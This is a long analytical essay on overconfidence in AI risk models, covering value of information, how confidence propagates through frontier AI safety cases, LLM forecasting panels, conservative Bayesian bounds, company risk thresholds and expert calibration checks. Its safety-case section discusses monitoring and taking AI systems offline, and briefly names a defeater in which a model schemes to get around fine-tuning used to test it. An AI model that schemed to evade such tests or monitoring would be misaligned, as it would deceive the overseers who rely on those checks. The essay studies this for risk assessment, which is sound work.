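Even an input that dominates the uncertainty isn't worth studying if no plausible answer would change what anyone does. The expected value of perfect information measures how much better a decision-maker could expect to do by learning an input before deciding:

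EVPI = E[payoff of the best choice once θ is known] − payoff expected from the best choice now

Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, show that narrow ranges usually make this value look too low. In one of their examples, a decision-maker can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or act, for a payoff of 1 − θ. The unknown θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −s and s. Acting is the better choice on average, but it is a mistake if θ turns out to be above 1. For s greater than 1,

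EVPI = s/4 + 1/(4s) − 1/2

If s is 3, perfect information is worth 0.33. An overprecise analyst who thinks s is 1.5 would value it at 0.04, and one who thinks s is 1 would give it no value, because acting would look right whatever the information showed.

The bias has this direction whenever payoffs are linear in the unknown quantity, which is roughly true of many decisions about risk. But Hammitt and Shlyakhter give a counterexample. If the payoff from acting is 1 − θ² and s is large, doing nothing is the safer choice and the value of information is 2/(3s). An analyst who thinks s is 2 when it is really 4 values the information at twice what it is worth. The analyst's range is too narrow, so it overstates the chance that θ is close to zero, where acting is better than doing nothing.

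Hammitt and Shlyakhter also measured the bias in 382 official forecasts of US energy use in 1990. If the loss from an error is proportional to its square, perfect information was worth 668 times as much as a normal curve with the forecasters' stated widths implied. A few huge errors account for most of that figure, which falls to about 15 if errors of more than ten stated standard deviations are excluded. They had to assume how much probability the forecasters meant their ranges to contain.

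Another of their examples has the same multiplicative form as an AI misuse model. A regulator must decide whether to allow a solvent for decaffeinating coffee. The cancer risk is the product of how much coffee people drink, how much solvent it contains and how potent the solvent is, all of them lognormal. The expected risk is 21 cancers per million drinkers, compared with 8.3 for the substitute, so without more information the regulator should ban the solvent. The last two columns give the value of information in cancers avoided per million drinkers:

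| Input | Share of log-variance | Perfect information | A realistic study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee consumption | 3% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Solvent in coffee | 13% | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| Potency | 83% | 6.4 | 0.0065 |

Potency dominates the uncertainty, and perfect information about it would be worth the most. But potency is so hard to measure that, under illustrative assumptions about accuracy, a realistic study of the solvent level would be worth about 100 times as much as a realistic study of potency. The most uncertain inputs of AI risk models may be similarly hard to measure. For example, the number of people who would attempt an attack with a future AI system may matter a great deal, but researchers have no good way to measure it.

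In the same example, if an overprecise expert had given a range for potency only 40% as wide on the log scale, the expected risk would have been 0.66 cancers per million, and the regulator would have reversed its decision and allowed the solvent. Learning the true risk before deciding would have seemed worth about 0.1 cancers per million instead of 6.8, so the regulator would also have seen much less reason to check the decision.

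### What dominates in published AI models

The disagreement among SaferAI's human experts suggests studying quantities such as the number of attackers first, but SaferAI's delta indices for the four main factors are about equal. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also finds that no factor consistently contributes most to the increase in risk from AI, although the number of attempts is never the largest driver. The attack steps that most influence the change in the chance of success are getting in, running code, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network and doing the final damage.

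Overconfidence about a single input could easily change these rankings. In the scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies, the LLM estimators' 90% ranges for state-of-the-art AI imply that the chance of success accounts for nearly half of the log-variance and the number of attempts for about a sixth, calculated roughly by treating the distributions as lognormal. If the true σ for the number of attempts were 1.7 times the stated one, and the σ for the chance of success stayed as stated, the number of attempts would account for more of the variance than the chance of success. That is a much smaller error than the factor of 2.44 implied when 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time.

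These models probably understate how much harm contributes to the uncertainty, at least for catastrophes. They don't vary the damage between attacks, so they can't show that a few attacks might cause most of the losses.

SaferAI also fixed some inputs. It didn't ask how AI would change steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. This is a reasonable way to save experts' time, because AI could raise each of those chances by less than a fifth. Fixing the AI system's capability could matter more. With the LLM estimators' figures for small-company ransomware, capability would account for only about 8% of the log-variance if the attackers' AI were equally likely to be at the state-of-the-art or the saturated level. The share could be considerably larger with the human experts' figures, because they thought that risk rises much more steeply with capability.

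In Bates's simulation, one of the two steps that mattered most for existential catastrophe was a late one, whether AI could go on to disempower humanity. Respondents' answers on that step varied widely even without the extremes, so the finding doesn't depend on a few outliers. But the widths in his model come only from disagreement among respondents, so a step they all misjudged in the same way would look unimportant, and multiplying its narrow width by 2.44 would barely change that.

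## How overconfidence carries through safety cases and risk thresholds

People who decide whether to release an AI system usually ask whether a safety case is convincing, or whether a risk estimate has crossed a threshold that requires action. Overconfidence can distort both judgments. A safety case that seems 95% certain may be only 70% certain if its authors were slightly too sure of each part. A threshold based on a high percentile of estimated risk triggers late if the input ranges are too narrow.

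### From leaf claims to the top claim

A safety case divides a top claim, such as "deploying this AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", into narrower claims. At the bottom are the leaf claims, which evidence supports directly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates how confidence passes from the leaf claims to the claims above them in part of an inability argument, which is an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to cause a certain harm.

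Their example concerns new kinds of cyberattack, which developers can't test for in advance. The developer claims that it would notice such an attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. Three leaf claims support this:

1. Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
2. The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
3. The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

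Each of the three leaf claims also needs a side-claim, a condition that must hold for its evidence to count. For the third leaf claim, the condition is that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. A fourth side-claim is that no time passes between the three stages. The seven-day claim therefore depends on three leaf claims and four side-claims, with probabilities p₁ to p₇ of being true.

If the components are independent, the chance that they are all true is their product:

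confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Without independence, an assessor can still calculate a lower limit. The chance that at least one component is false can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances of being false, so

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

This second rule, called the sum of doubts, is exact only when no two components can be false together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly describe it as exact when the doubts are independent.

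For illustration, they gave the leaf claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying these gives 0.43, while adding up the doubts (0.4, 0.1 and 0.2) and subtracting the total from 1 gives 0.3. Including the side-claims lowered the first figure to about 0.2 and the second to 0. Under either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component to be 95% confident in the seven-day claim.

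Now suppose the assessors do report 99.3% for each component, but claims they hold with that confidence are true only 95% of the time:

| Chance that each of seven components is true | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |

The assessors would report 95% confidence in a claim that has a 70% chance of being true. The error in each component is small compared with those in the calibration experiments, where students' 98% ranges missed the truth nearly half the time. It is also hard to notice, because an overconfident assessor would get about one in 20 component claims wrong, while a well-calibrated assessor would usually get none wrong.

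The seven components are a small part of a full safety case. With 50 independent components, each would need 99.9% confidence for the whole case to reach 95%. If the assessors reported 99.9% for claims that were true 99% of the time, the actual probability that all 50 held would be 61%.

Both rules treat every component as necessary, which can make the result too low. For example, if monitoring took two days instead of one but the developer updated the safety case in three days, the system would still be offline within a week. Barrett and colleagues also note that a more thorough case gets a lower score, because each extra claim adds some doubt. The method they used lets assessors offset this by adjusting the result by hand, but the adjustment is another judgment that could be overconfident.

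The two rules come from Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 method. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they write that they "no longer recommend them for general use". The rules always give low confidence in the top claim of a large case, and they mostly ignore how the argument works. The claims supporting a conclusion may each cover a different part of it, or they may be separate checks on the same thing. Adding a separate check should raise confidence.

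### Shared causes and independent arguments

The three leaf claims in the example share some causes. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may be behind the monitoring, the updates and the shutdown. As with the steps of an attack, this dependence raises the chance that all the claims are true. If seven claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 70% if they are independent and as high as 95% if they always fail together.

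Dependence between separate arguments for the same claim can make it more likely that all of them are unsound. Suppose a developer has two arguments that a system can't carry out a certain attack, one based on tests of the system and one based on a study of its internal workings. If each has a 5% chance of being unsound and they are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. But if 2 percentage points of each 5% come from a flaw that affects both, such as a wrong assumption about what the attack requires, the chance rises to about 2.1%.

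Overconfidence also causes a larger relative error when a safety case combines independent arguments, because assessors multiply the chances that each is unsound. If two independent arguments each have a 0.7% chance of being unsound, both will be unsound about once in 20,000 cases. If the chance is really 5%, both will be unsound once in 400 cases, or 51 times as often. A second argument is still worth having, since even at 5%, two arguments are 20 times less likely to both be unsound than one argument is alone. But assessors can't justify extremely high confidence by multiplying small probabilities unless they know that the probabilities are accurate and that the arguments don't share a flaw.

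### Leaf probabilities from a language model

Some leaf claims follow almost directly from the evidence, such as a claim about a system's score on a test. Others are forecasts, such as a claim that executives would take a profitable system offline within a day. That forecast depends on how executives behave under pressure, and a successful drill is weak evidence of that.

For such claims, Barrett and colleagues tried a Delphi panel made up entirely of LLMs. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, played 50 experts with 40 different roles. The experts gave probabilities, saw a summary of the group's answers and revised their own, for up to five rounds. The process stopped early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed least between rounds.

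Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel had a better calibration score than the site's human forecasters and gave less extreme probabilities. This is encouraging for ordinary forecasts, but a safety case needs claims that are about 99% certain, and a panel that avoids extreme probabilities provides little evidence about how reliable such claims are.

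Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters, which are reasons why part of the safety case might fail. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 71% that cyber risks could outpace monitoring and 67% that developers would have incentives not to shut a system down. The eighth, that a model schemes to get around the fine-tuning used to test it, got 19%. The researchers expect developers to fix or reduce most of these problems before relying on the case.

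Across ten runs of the whole procedure, each estimate had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. This spread measures how repeatable the answers are, not how accurate they are. Like the MIT study's intervals, it is too narrow to use as an input's range. The weighting has a similar weakness, since an expert that never changes its answer can still be wrong.

High confidence in a leaf claim may also have little to do with the evidence. If an assessor was 98% sure before seeing a test result and 99% sure afterward, nearly all that confidence came from the earlier belief. In Assurance 2.0, assessors therefore compare their confidence before and after seeing the evidence. Reviewers can then see which claims depend mostly on prior opinion, although the comparison won't correct an assessor's overconfidence.

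### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even perfectly calibrated inputs don't protect an analyst from using the wrong model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem using the safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. They pointed out that a calculated risk is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

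P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The first row of the table shows this case, and the others vary the numbers:

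| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 100 | 10% | 5.05% |

When the calculated risk is tiny, making it a thousand times smaller barely changes the overall risk, but underestimating the chance of a flaw in the argument by a factor of ten makes the overall estimate ten times too low. When the calculated risk is about 5%, a small chance of a flaw hardly matters. The formula therefore matters more for a developer who claims that a catastrophe is nearly impossible than for someone who thinks it fairly likely.

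Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on serious errors, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Most of those errors would not overturn a conclusion. Neither figure can be used directly as the chance that a safety argument fails, but they suggest that putting that chance at one in a thousand is optimistic.

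To estimate that chance more carefully, Ord and colleagues consider separately whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculations are correct. An AI risk model could fail on the second point by leaving out a route to harm, as critics said Carlsmith's premises did. Widening the input ranges would not fix this, because none of the inputs represents the missing route.

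Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument might overstate the risk instead of understating it, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other estimate would be higher. It is harder to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed, because there is usually no calculation for that case. In the four-factor example, the narrow inputs gave a 1 in 3,500 chance that harm exceeds $1 billion. If there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, and a 2% chance of such harm if it is, the overall chance is about 1 in 440. Raising the 2% to 10% makes the overall chance about 1 in 100.

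### Conservative Bayesian inference

Reliability engineers have developed a way to reason about a safety claim without pretending to know what happens if it is false. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, start with a claim that the probability of an accident per use is at most q_L. The assessor has confidence p_L in that claim and is sure that, even if it is false, the probability is no more than q_H. The chance of an accident on the next use is then at most

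p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

If an aircraft maker claims one accident in a billion flights with 99% confidence, and the rate can't be worse than one in a thousand even if the claim is wrong, the probability of an accident per flight is at most about one in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. An assessor who isn't willing to limit how bad the system could be must use q_H = 1, which assumes the system is certain to fail if the claim is wrong. In an example from Strigini (2023), 90% confidence in a claim of one in a million leaves a risk per mission of up to about 10%.

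Overconfidence in a safety case makes the bound on the final risk too low. Suppose a developer claims that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar AI-enabled attack is at most 1%, and that the chance is at most 20% if this claim is wrong. With 95% confidence in the claim, the bound is about 2%. If the confidence should have been 70%, as in the seven-component example, the bound should have been 6.7%.

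Safe operation lowers the bound. After n uses without an accident, a very dangerous system would probably have failed already, so the worst remaining possibility is a failure rate of roughly 1 in n. Bishop and colleagues find this worst case and update the confidence in the claim using a method from *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). If an assessor has 80% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000, about 1,000 accident-free uses bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. By the same calculation, an assessor with 50% confidence would need about 3,000.

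*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a more general version. The assessor states only the probabilities that strong evidence supports, for example a 70% chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 and a 95% chance that it is below 1 in 1,000. The method then finds which of the distributions that fit these probabilities gives the worst prediction. This avoids arbitrarily choosing a smooth curve, which can greatly change the tail of a risk model.

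The result is cautious only relative to what the assessor stated. If the 95% should have been 80%, the search covers the wrong distributions and the true risk can exceed the "worst case". Salako and Muhammad also stress that a distribution that is cautious for one prediction may not be cautious for another. They model uses as independent, and cite work showing that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

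AI systems often violate that assumption. Attackers search for requests that work rather than sending random ones, and they can repeat any that succeed. Developers also replace their systems every few months, and a record of safe use with one system is weaker evidence about the next. Conservative Bayesian methods are therefore most useful to AI developers for showing how much of a claimed low risk depends on confidence in the argument.

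### Whether to put numbers on safety cases

In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of the 19 safety practitioners interviewed had a negative view of quantified confidence, and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that qualitative evidence could be reduced to a single reliable number. An earlier review had found that several proposed methods for quantifying confidence gave implausible results in some cases, and that their proponents usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them.

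Bloomfield and Rushby describe failures involving both numerical and verbal expressions of uncertainty. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, engineers were seriously concerned about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that left out much of the uncertainty. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argued in *Confidence* that risk assessment requires a numerical statement of confidence in the safety claim.

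*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a different criticism of AI safety cases, that they mostly justify a finished system at the point of release. In other industries, engineers identify hazards and reduce risks from the first design until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because it passed its final tests. Feakins and colleagues observe that most AI safety cases are qualitative and expect many quantitative methods from engineering to work poorly for AI, but they don't argue against using numbers in principle.

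They also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Barrett and colleagues have a related concern that people who build a safety case for their own product are motivated to reach a favorable conclusion. They recommend that outside reviewers look for defeaters, explicitly aiming to find flaws.

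Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove overconfidence. If a safety case expresses "high confidence" in each of seven claims, a reader can't tell whether that means 90%, which gives a 48% chance that all seven are true, or 99.3%, which gives 95%. But a precise figure for the top claim could mislead readers just as badly. It is safer to start with the confidence that a decision requires, calculate the confidence each claim would need, and then ask whether anyone could justify it. Barrett and colleagues' 99.3% is informative in this way even though they invented their leaf probabilities.

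### Thresholds in law and company policy

Laws on advanced AI call for risk estimates but give little guidance on how to make them. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, which covers how providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, signatories are to model and estimate systemic risks. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts don't agree on what the state of the art is. A company could therefore multiply uncalibrated guesses together and argue that it had followed the Code.

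California's SB 53 covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* explains. But the law penalizes a developer only for breaking its own safety framework, so the law's effect depends largely on what companies write in their frameworks.

As of mid-2026, companies mostly stated their thresholds for biological misuse in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's referred to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Google DeepMind's to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The standard in Anthropic's policy was "a compelling argument that there is no significant increase in likelihood" of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. None of these phrases gives a probability, so two assessors could agree on the wording while one had a 1% risk in mind and the other 10%.

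The companies partly allowed for this uncertainty by taking precautions before they were sure. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its threshold without definitive evidence, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. Taking precautions when danger can't be ruled out has a similar effect to using a high percentile of the risk, but outsiders can't see how high.

Anthropic has also used a numerical threshold. In its trials with experts, it looked for whether help from the model doubled the scores that participants' plans received. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, both just below the threshold. Anthropic reported these figures without confidence intervals, and comparing a single estimate with a threshold ignores the estimate's uncertainty. If the Claude Opus 4.5 figure had a standard error of about 15%, there would be a 46% chance that the true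 value was above 2.

### A trigger at the 90th percentile

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, proposes a rule for biological risk that takes uncertainty into account. Experts would give ranges for the uplift at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine them into a distribution for the overall uplift ratio, the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Companies would have to act when the 90th percentile of that distribution passed a preset limit. With a limit of 2, for example, they would act once there was a 10% chance that AI at least doubled attackers' chance of success. Most of the uplift would also have to come from the stages that currently hold attackers back the most. The rule is a target for future work, because nobody has yet collected the estimates it needs.

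Compressed inputs would delay this trigger. Suppose the uplift ratio is the product of three independent lognormal factors, and experts give each a 90% range that extends a factor of 1.2 on either side of its median. The 90th percentile of the product is then 1.28 times its median, so the trigger fires when the median uplift reaches 1.56. If the ranges contain the truth only half the time, the 90th percentile should be 1.82 times the median, and the trigger should have fired at a median of 1.10:

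| | Ranges hold the truth 90% of the time | Ranges hold the truth 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile divided by median | 1.28 | 1.82 |
| Median uplift at which the trigger should fire | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| Chance of at least a doubling when the median is 1.56 | 10% | 30% |

If the median uplift grew by 10% every three months, the overconfident panel's estimates would set off the trigger about 11 months late. By then the chance of at least a doubling would be 30%, three times the rule's intended limit. The rule would have to use the 99.9th percentile to trigger on time with the narrow ranges. The delay would be longer if the experts' errors were positively correlated across stages and the simulation ignored this.

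Wide ranges create a different problem, because they can trigger action against nearly every system, including harmless ones. If each expert's range extended a factor of 1.5 in either direction and contained the true value only half the time, a well-calibrated distribution would exceed the limit even when the median showed no uplift. A developer who wants to release a system therefore benefits from narrow ranges, which is a reason for someone else to choose the experts and check their calibration.

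For cyber risk, the same proposal uses a trigger based on a measured result instead. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its system completed a full simulated attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. Formally, the lower confidence limit on the completion rate must be above zero, which a single success satisfies. Expert overprecision can't delay this trigger, but running too few trials can, because a system that fails all ten of its attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

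The proposal also includes a rough calculation of expected harm, in which public access to the strongest systems of spring 2026 adds about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. This figure is proportional to an estimate of current losses, which is $500 billion a year with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the added harm stays far above the proposal's reference level of $1 billion. For access limited to vetted customers, however, the estimate comes within a factor of two of $1 billion at the top of the range, so a modest error in the inputs could change the conclusion.

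## How to detect distributions that are too narrow

Analysts can test whether experts' ranges are too narrow before a threshold or safety case depends on them. The strongest evidence comes from asking the same experts questions with verifiable answers. Without such questions, analysts can look for contradictions in the experts' answers or compare their ranges with past errors in similar forecasts.

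### Cooke's classical model

One seed question for a panel on food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained *Salmonella*. Cooke and colleagues report that the answer was 200 and that the 48 experts' medians averaged 533. Cooke's method for scoring such answers is called the classical model because it resembles a classical hypothesis test. It gives each expert two scores and then a weight.

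An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible values into four bands. If she is calibrated, the truth should fall in them with probabilities p = (5%, 45%, 45%, 5%). The analyst counts the share of true values in each band, s₁ to s₄, and measures the mismatch over N questions:

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least as large as D by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only a rough approximation when there are as few as ten questions.

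The information score is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers every expert's answers and the truth, with some margin. If wᵢ is the share of the background range in band i, the score is the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/wᵢ), averaged over the questions.

Suppose two experts answer ten questions, each with a background range from 0 to 100. For every question, expert A gives 20, 50 and 80 as her three percentiles, and expert B gives 40, 50 and 60.

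| | Calibrated expert (expected) | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truths below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Mismatch D | | 0.89 | 10.6 |
| Statistical accuracy | | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Information | | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy × information | | 0.19 | 0.016 |

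B's ranges are a third as wide as A's, which makes his information score five times hers, but her accuracy score is 59 times his. Weighting the experts by the product of the two scores gives A 92% of the weight and B 8%. The full method also excludes experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff. The analyst tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the pooled distribution the highest product of accuracy and information. Any cutoff between B's score and A's would give A all the weight. Cooke and Goossens report that a single expert got all the weight in 15 of their 45 panels.

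A low accuracy score can come from biased estimates rather than ranges that are too narrow. An expert whose ranges contained nine of ten true values would score only 0.003 if all ten were above her medians, because her estimates were consistently too low. In a panel on how radioactive particles settle, 13 of the 14 true values were above the median of the equally weighted experts. Analysts should therefore check how many true values fell in each band as well as the score. Many in both outer bands suggest overprecision, but if most are on the same side of the median, that suggests bias.

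Ten questions are enough to detect severe overprecision but not moderate overprecision. Suppose an analyst flags any expert whose 90% ranges miss the true value on at least four of ten questions. This would wrongly flag about 1% of calibrated experts. It would catch 83% of experts whose ranges contain the true value half the time, but only 35% of those whose ranges contain it 70% of the time. If the analyst instead asked 20 questions and flagged experts with at least five misses, this would catch 76% of the experts whose ranges contain the true value 70% of the time and wrongly flag 4% of calibrated experts.

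*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) found that only 133 of 516 experts passed the test with an accuracy score above 0.05, although most panels had at least one who did.

### Whether to weight experts by their scores

Scoring experts can reveal ranges that are too narrow, even if the analyst doesn't then use the scores as weights. Researchers have argued for almost two decades about whether to weight experts this way.

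When the same seed questions are used to set the weights and to test them, performance weights nearly always beat equal weights. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested performance weights on new questions by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the others and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 panels, where performance weights did significantly better, and then to 40, where they found no significant difference.

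Cooke and his supporters object that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. If an expert got a question badly wrong, removing it raises her weight in the combination then used to predict that question. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, also could not match six of Lin and Cheng's 28 panels to any in his database, and found large differences in the scores of other panels.

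*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) instead set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, averaging the results over every possible split. Performance weights had the higher product of accuracy and information in 26 of 33 panels, and a later update by Cooke and colleagues found the same in 42 of 49. Cooke co-wrote both studies, but the data are public.

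That result is less encouraging for an analyst worried about narrow ranges, because performance weights did better by producing more informative distributions, which were slightly less accurate. Their average accuracy score on the test questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. If each test used two questions and the errors came only from the width of the ranges, these averages would correspond to 90% ranges that contain the true value about 74% of the time with performance weights and 88% with equal weights. Performance weights do seem to find better centers, since the typical error of their medians was about 12% smaller than that of equal weights. This is a reason to use them when an analyst mainly needs a good central estimate, but equal weights may be better for getting a reliable 95th percentile.

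The weights can also be unstable. One panel on melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Eight of the experts received weight in at least one of the 560 splits, and seven of those eight received all of the weight in some splits and none in others. The cross-validation results are therefore better evidence for the method in general than for the weights in any one panel.

Rae and Alexander summarize a different objection from Bolger and Rowe, who argue that seed questions mostly test skill at expressing probabilities, so a person who knows little but is well calibrated can outscore a better-informed colleague who is overconfident. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that he sees no reason why it would not carry over to the other questions. The objection is a reason for caution about weights, but it matters less for detecting overprecision, because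 there the analyst wants to measure calibration. Rae and Alexander prefer simple averages, citing Clemen's 1989 review of forecasting research. The NRC's 2024 guidance leaves the weighting of experts to future work.

### Checks that need no answers

Rae and Alexander point out that disagreement between experts sets a minimum for how uncertain they should be. Suppose five experts estimate the number of capable attackers at 20, 50, 100, 400 and 1,000, and each gives a 90% range from a third of their estimate to three times it. On a natural log scale, each range implies a standard deviation of 0.67, but the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.57. If the ranges were calibrated and the experts' errors independent, fewer than one panel in 5,000 would disagree this much. To match the disagreement, each range should extend by a factor of about 13 in both directions.

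This comparison can detect a panel in which everyone's ranges are too narrow, which SaferAI's correlation between width and distance from the average cannot. The analyst should use estimates made before the group discussion, and should first check that the experts understood the question the same way, because otherwise they will appear to disagree about the answer. Agreement doesn't show that the ranges are wide enough, since experts can share the same mistake.

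An analyst can also ask for the same quantity in two ways. An expert who gives $9 million as the 95th percentile of damage should, when asked later, put the chance of damage above $9 million at about 5%. If she says 15%, one of her answers is wrong. If she gives each of four independent inputs a range of a factor of three, her range for their product should span a factor of nine. A direct estimate of the product with a range of only a factor of three would contradict her input ranges, unless she has reason to think errors in the inputs cancel out.

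Bates's survey fails a check of this kind, since respondents' answers about the steps implied a much lower overall risk than their direct estimates of it. Such a gap shows that the answers are less certain than they look, but it doesn't show which estimate to trust. Rae and Alexander find mixed evidence on whether breaking a forecast into parts makes it more accurate. Errors in the parts may cancel, but the breakdown may be wrong, or experts may misunderstand which part they are estimating.

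Ranges should also widen as the analyst asks for more confidence. If an expert's 50% range for a lognormal quantity extends a factor of 2, her 90% range should extend a factor of 5.4 and her 99% range a factor of 14. An expert whose 99% range is barely wider than her 90% range is making the same mistake as Alpert and Raiffa's students.

More distant forecasts should have wider ranges too. Suppose an expert is uncertain by a factor of 2 about how much attacks will grow in one year. After four years she should be uncertain by a factor of 4 if growth in each year is independent of growth in the others, and by a factor of 16 if every year has the same unknown growth rate. SaferAI's LLM estimators failed a related check when they gave proportionally narrower ranges for the damage from a future AI system than for the damage from existing ones.

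Finally, an analyst can compare two rounds of the same elicitation. If an expert's first 90% range is well calibrated, the truth falls outside it 10% of the time. Her revised best guess should fall outside it less often, because some uncertainty remains after the discussion and the guess should usually move only part of the way to the truth. SaferAI's nine experts each gave 50 sets of answers in two rounds, so there are up to 450 pairs to check. If many more than 45 revised guesses fell outside the original ranges, the panel's first ranges were too narrow. Some experts may have moved only to conform, but an expert who moves outside her original range under social pressure was probably not 90% sure of it.

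At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported on in September 2026, participants suggested further checks for models that cannot be compared with outcomes. One is whether the ranking of inputs by Shapley value stays the same when different people supply the estimates. A stable ranking isn't evidence that the distributions are wide enough, though, since every expert could be overprecise to the same degree. Another check is to build several models with different structures and compare their results. If two models give 90% ranges that don't overlap, at least one range excludes the truth. Jackson and colleagues accept that passing such checks doesn't guarantee an accurate model.

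### Comparisons with past errors and partial outcomes

Records of similar forecasts show how wide a range should have been. The old forecasts of population and energy use that Shlyakhter studied missed by more than four stated standard deviations far too often, so anyone who offers much narrower ranges for AI misuse than those errors suggest should explain why AI misuse is easier to predict. Forecasts about AI are a closer comparison. When the UK AI Security Institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber tasks, the implied growth over a year rose from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. A one-year forecast based on the old estimate, with a range much narrower than a factor of two either way, would have excluded the new one.

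Near misses could provide many more outcomes for testing a model than catastrophes do. For every ransomware attack that succeeds, defenders may stop several after the criminals have entered the network, and analysts could use those cases to test the model's estimates for the early steps. But Jackson and colleagues report that near misses are poorly documented. Public records of software vulnerabilities, for instance, typically don't note whether AI helped to find or exploit them, and developers may publicize successes more than failures.

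The same problem affects backtests, in which an analyst runs the model on a past period and compares its output with what happened. Workshop participants noted that sources' estimates of damage differ widely. If two reputable sources differ by a factor of three about last year's losses, an expert's range for next year's should be at least that wide. But a single total is a weak test of a range's width. SaferAI's models implied about $600 million in ransom income, against a reported $813 million, but many different ranges would be consistent with both figures.

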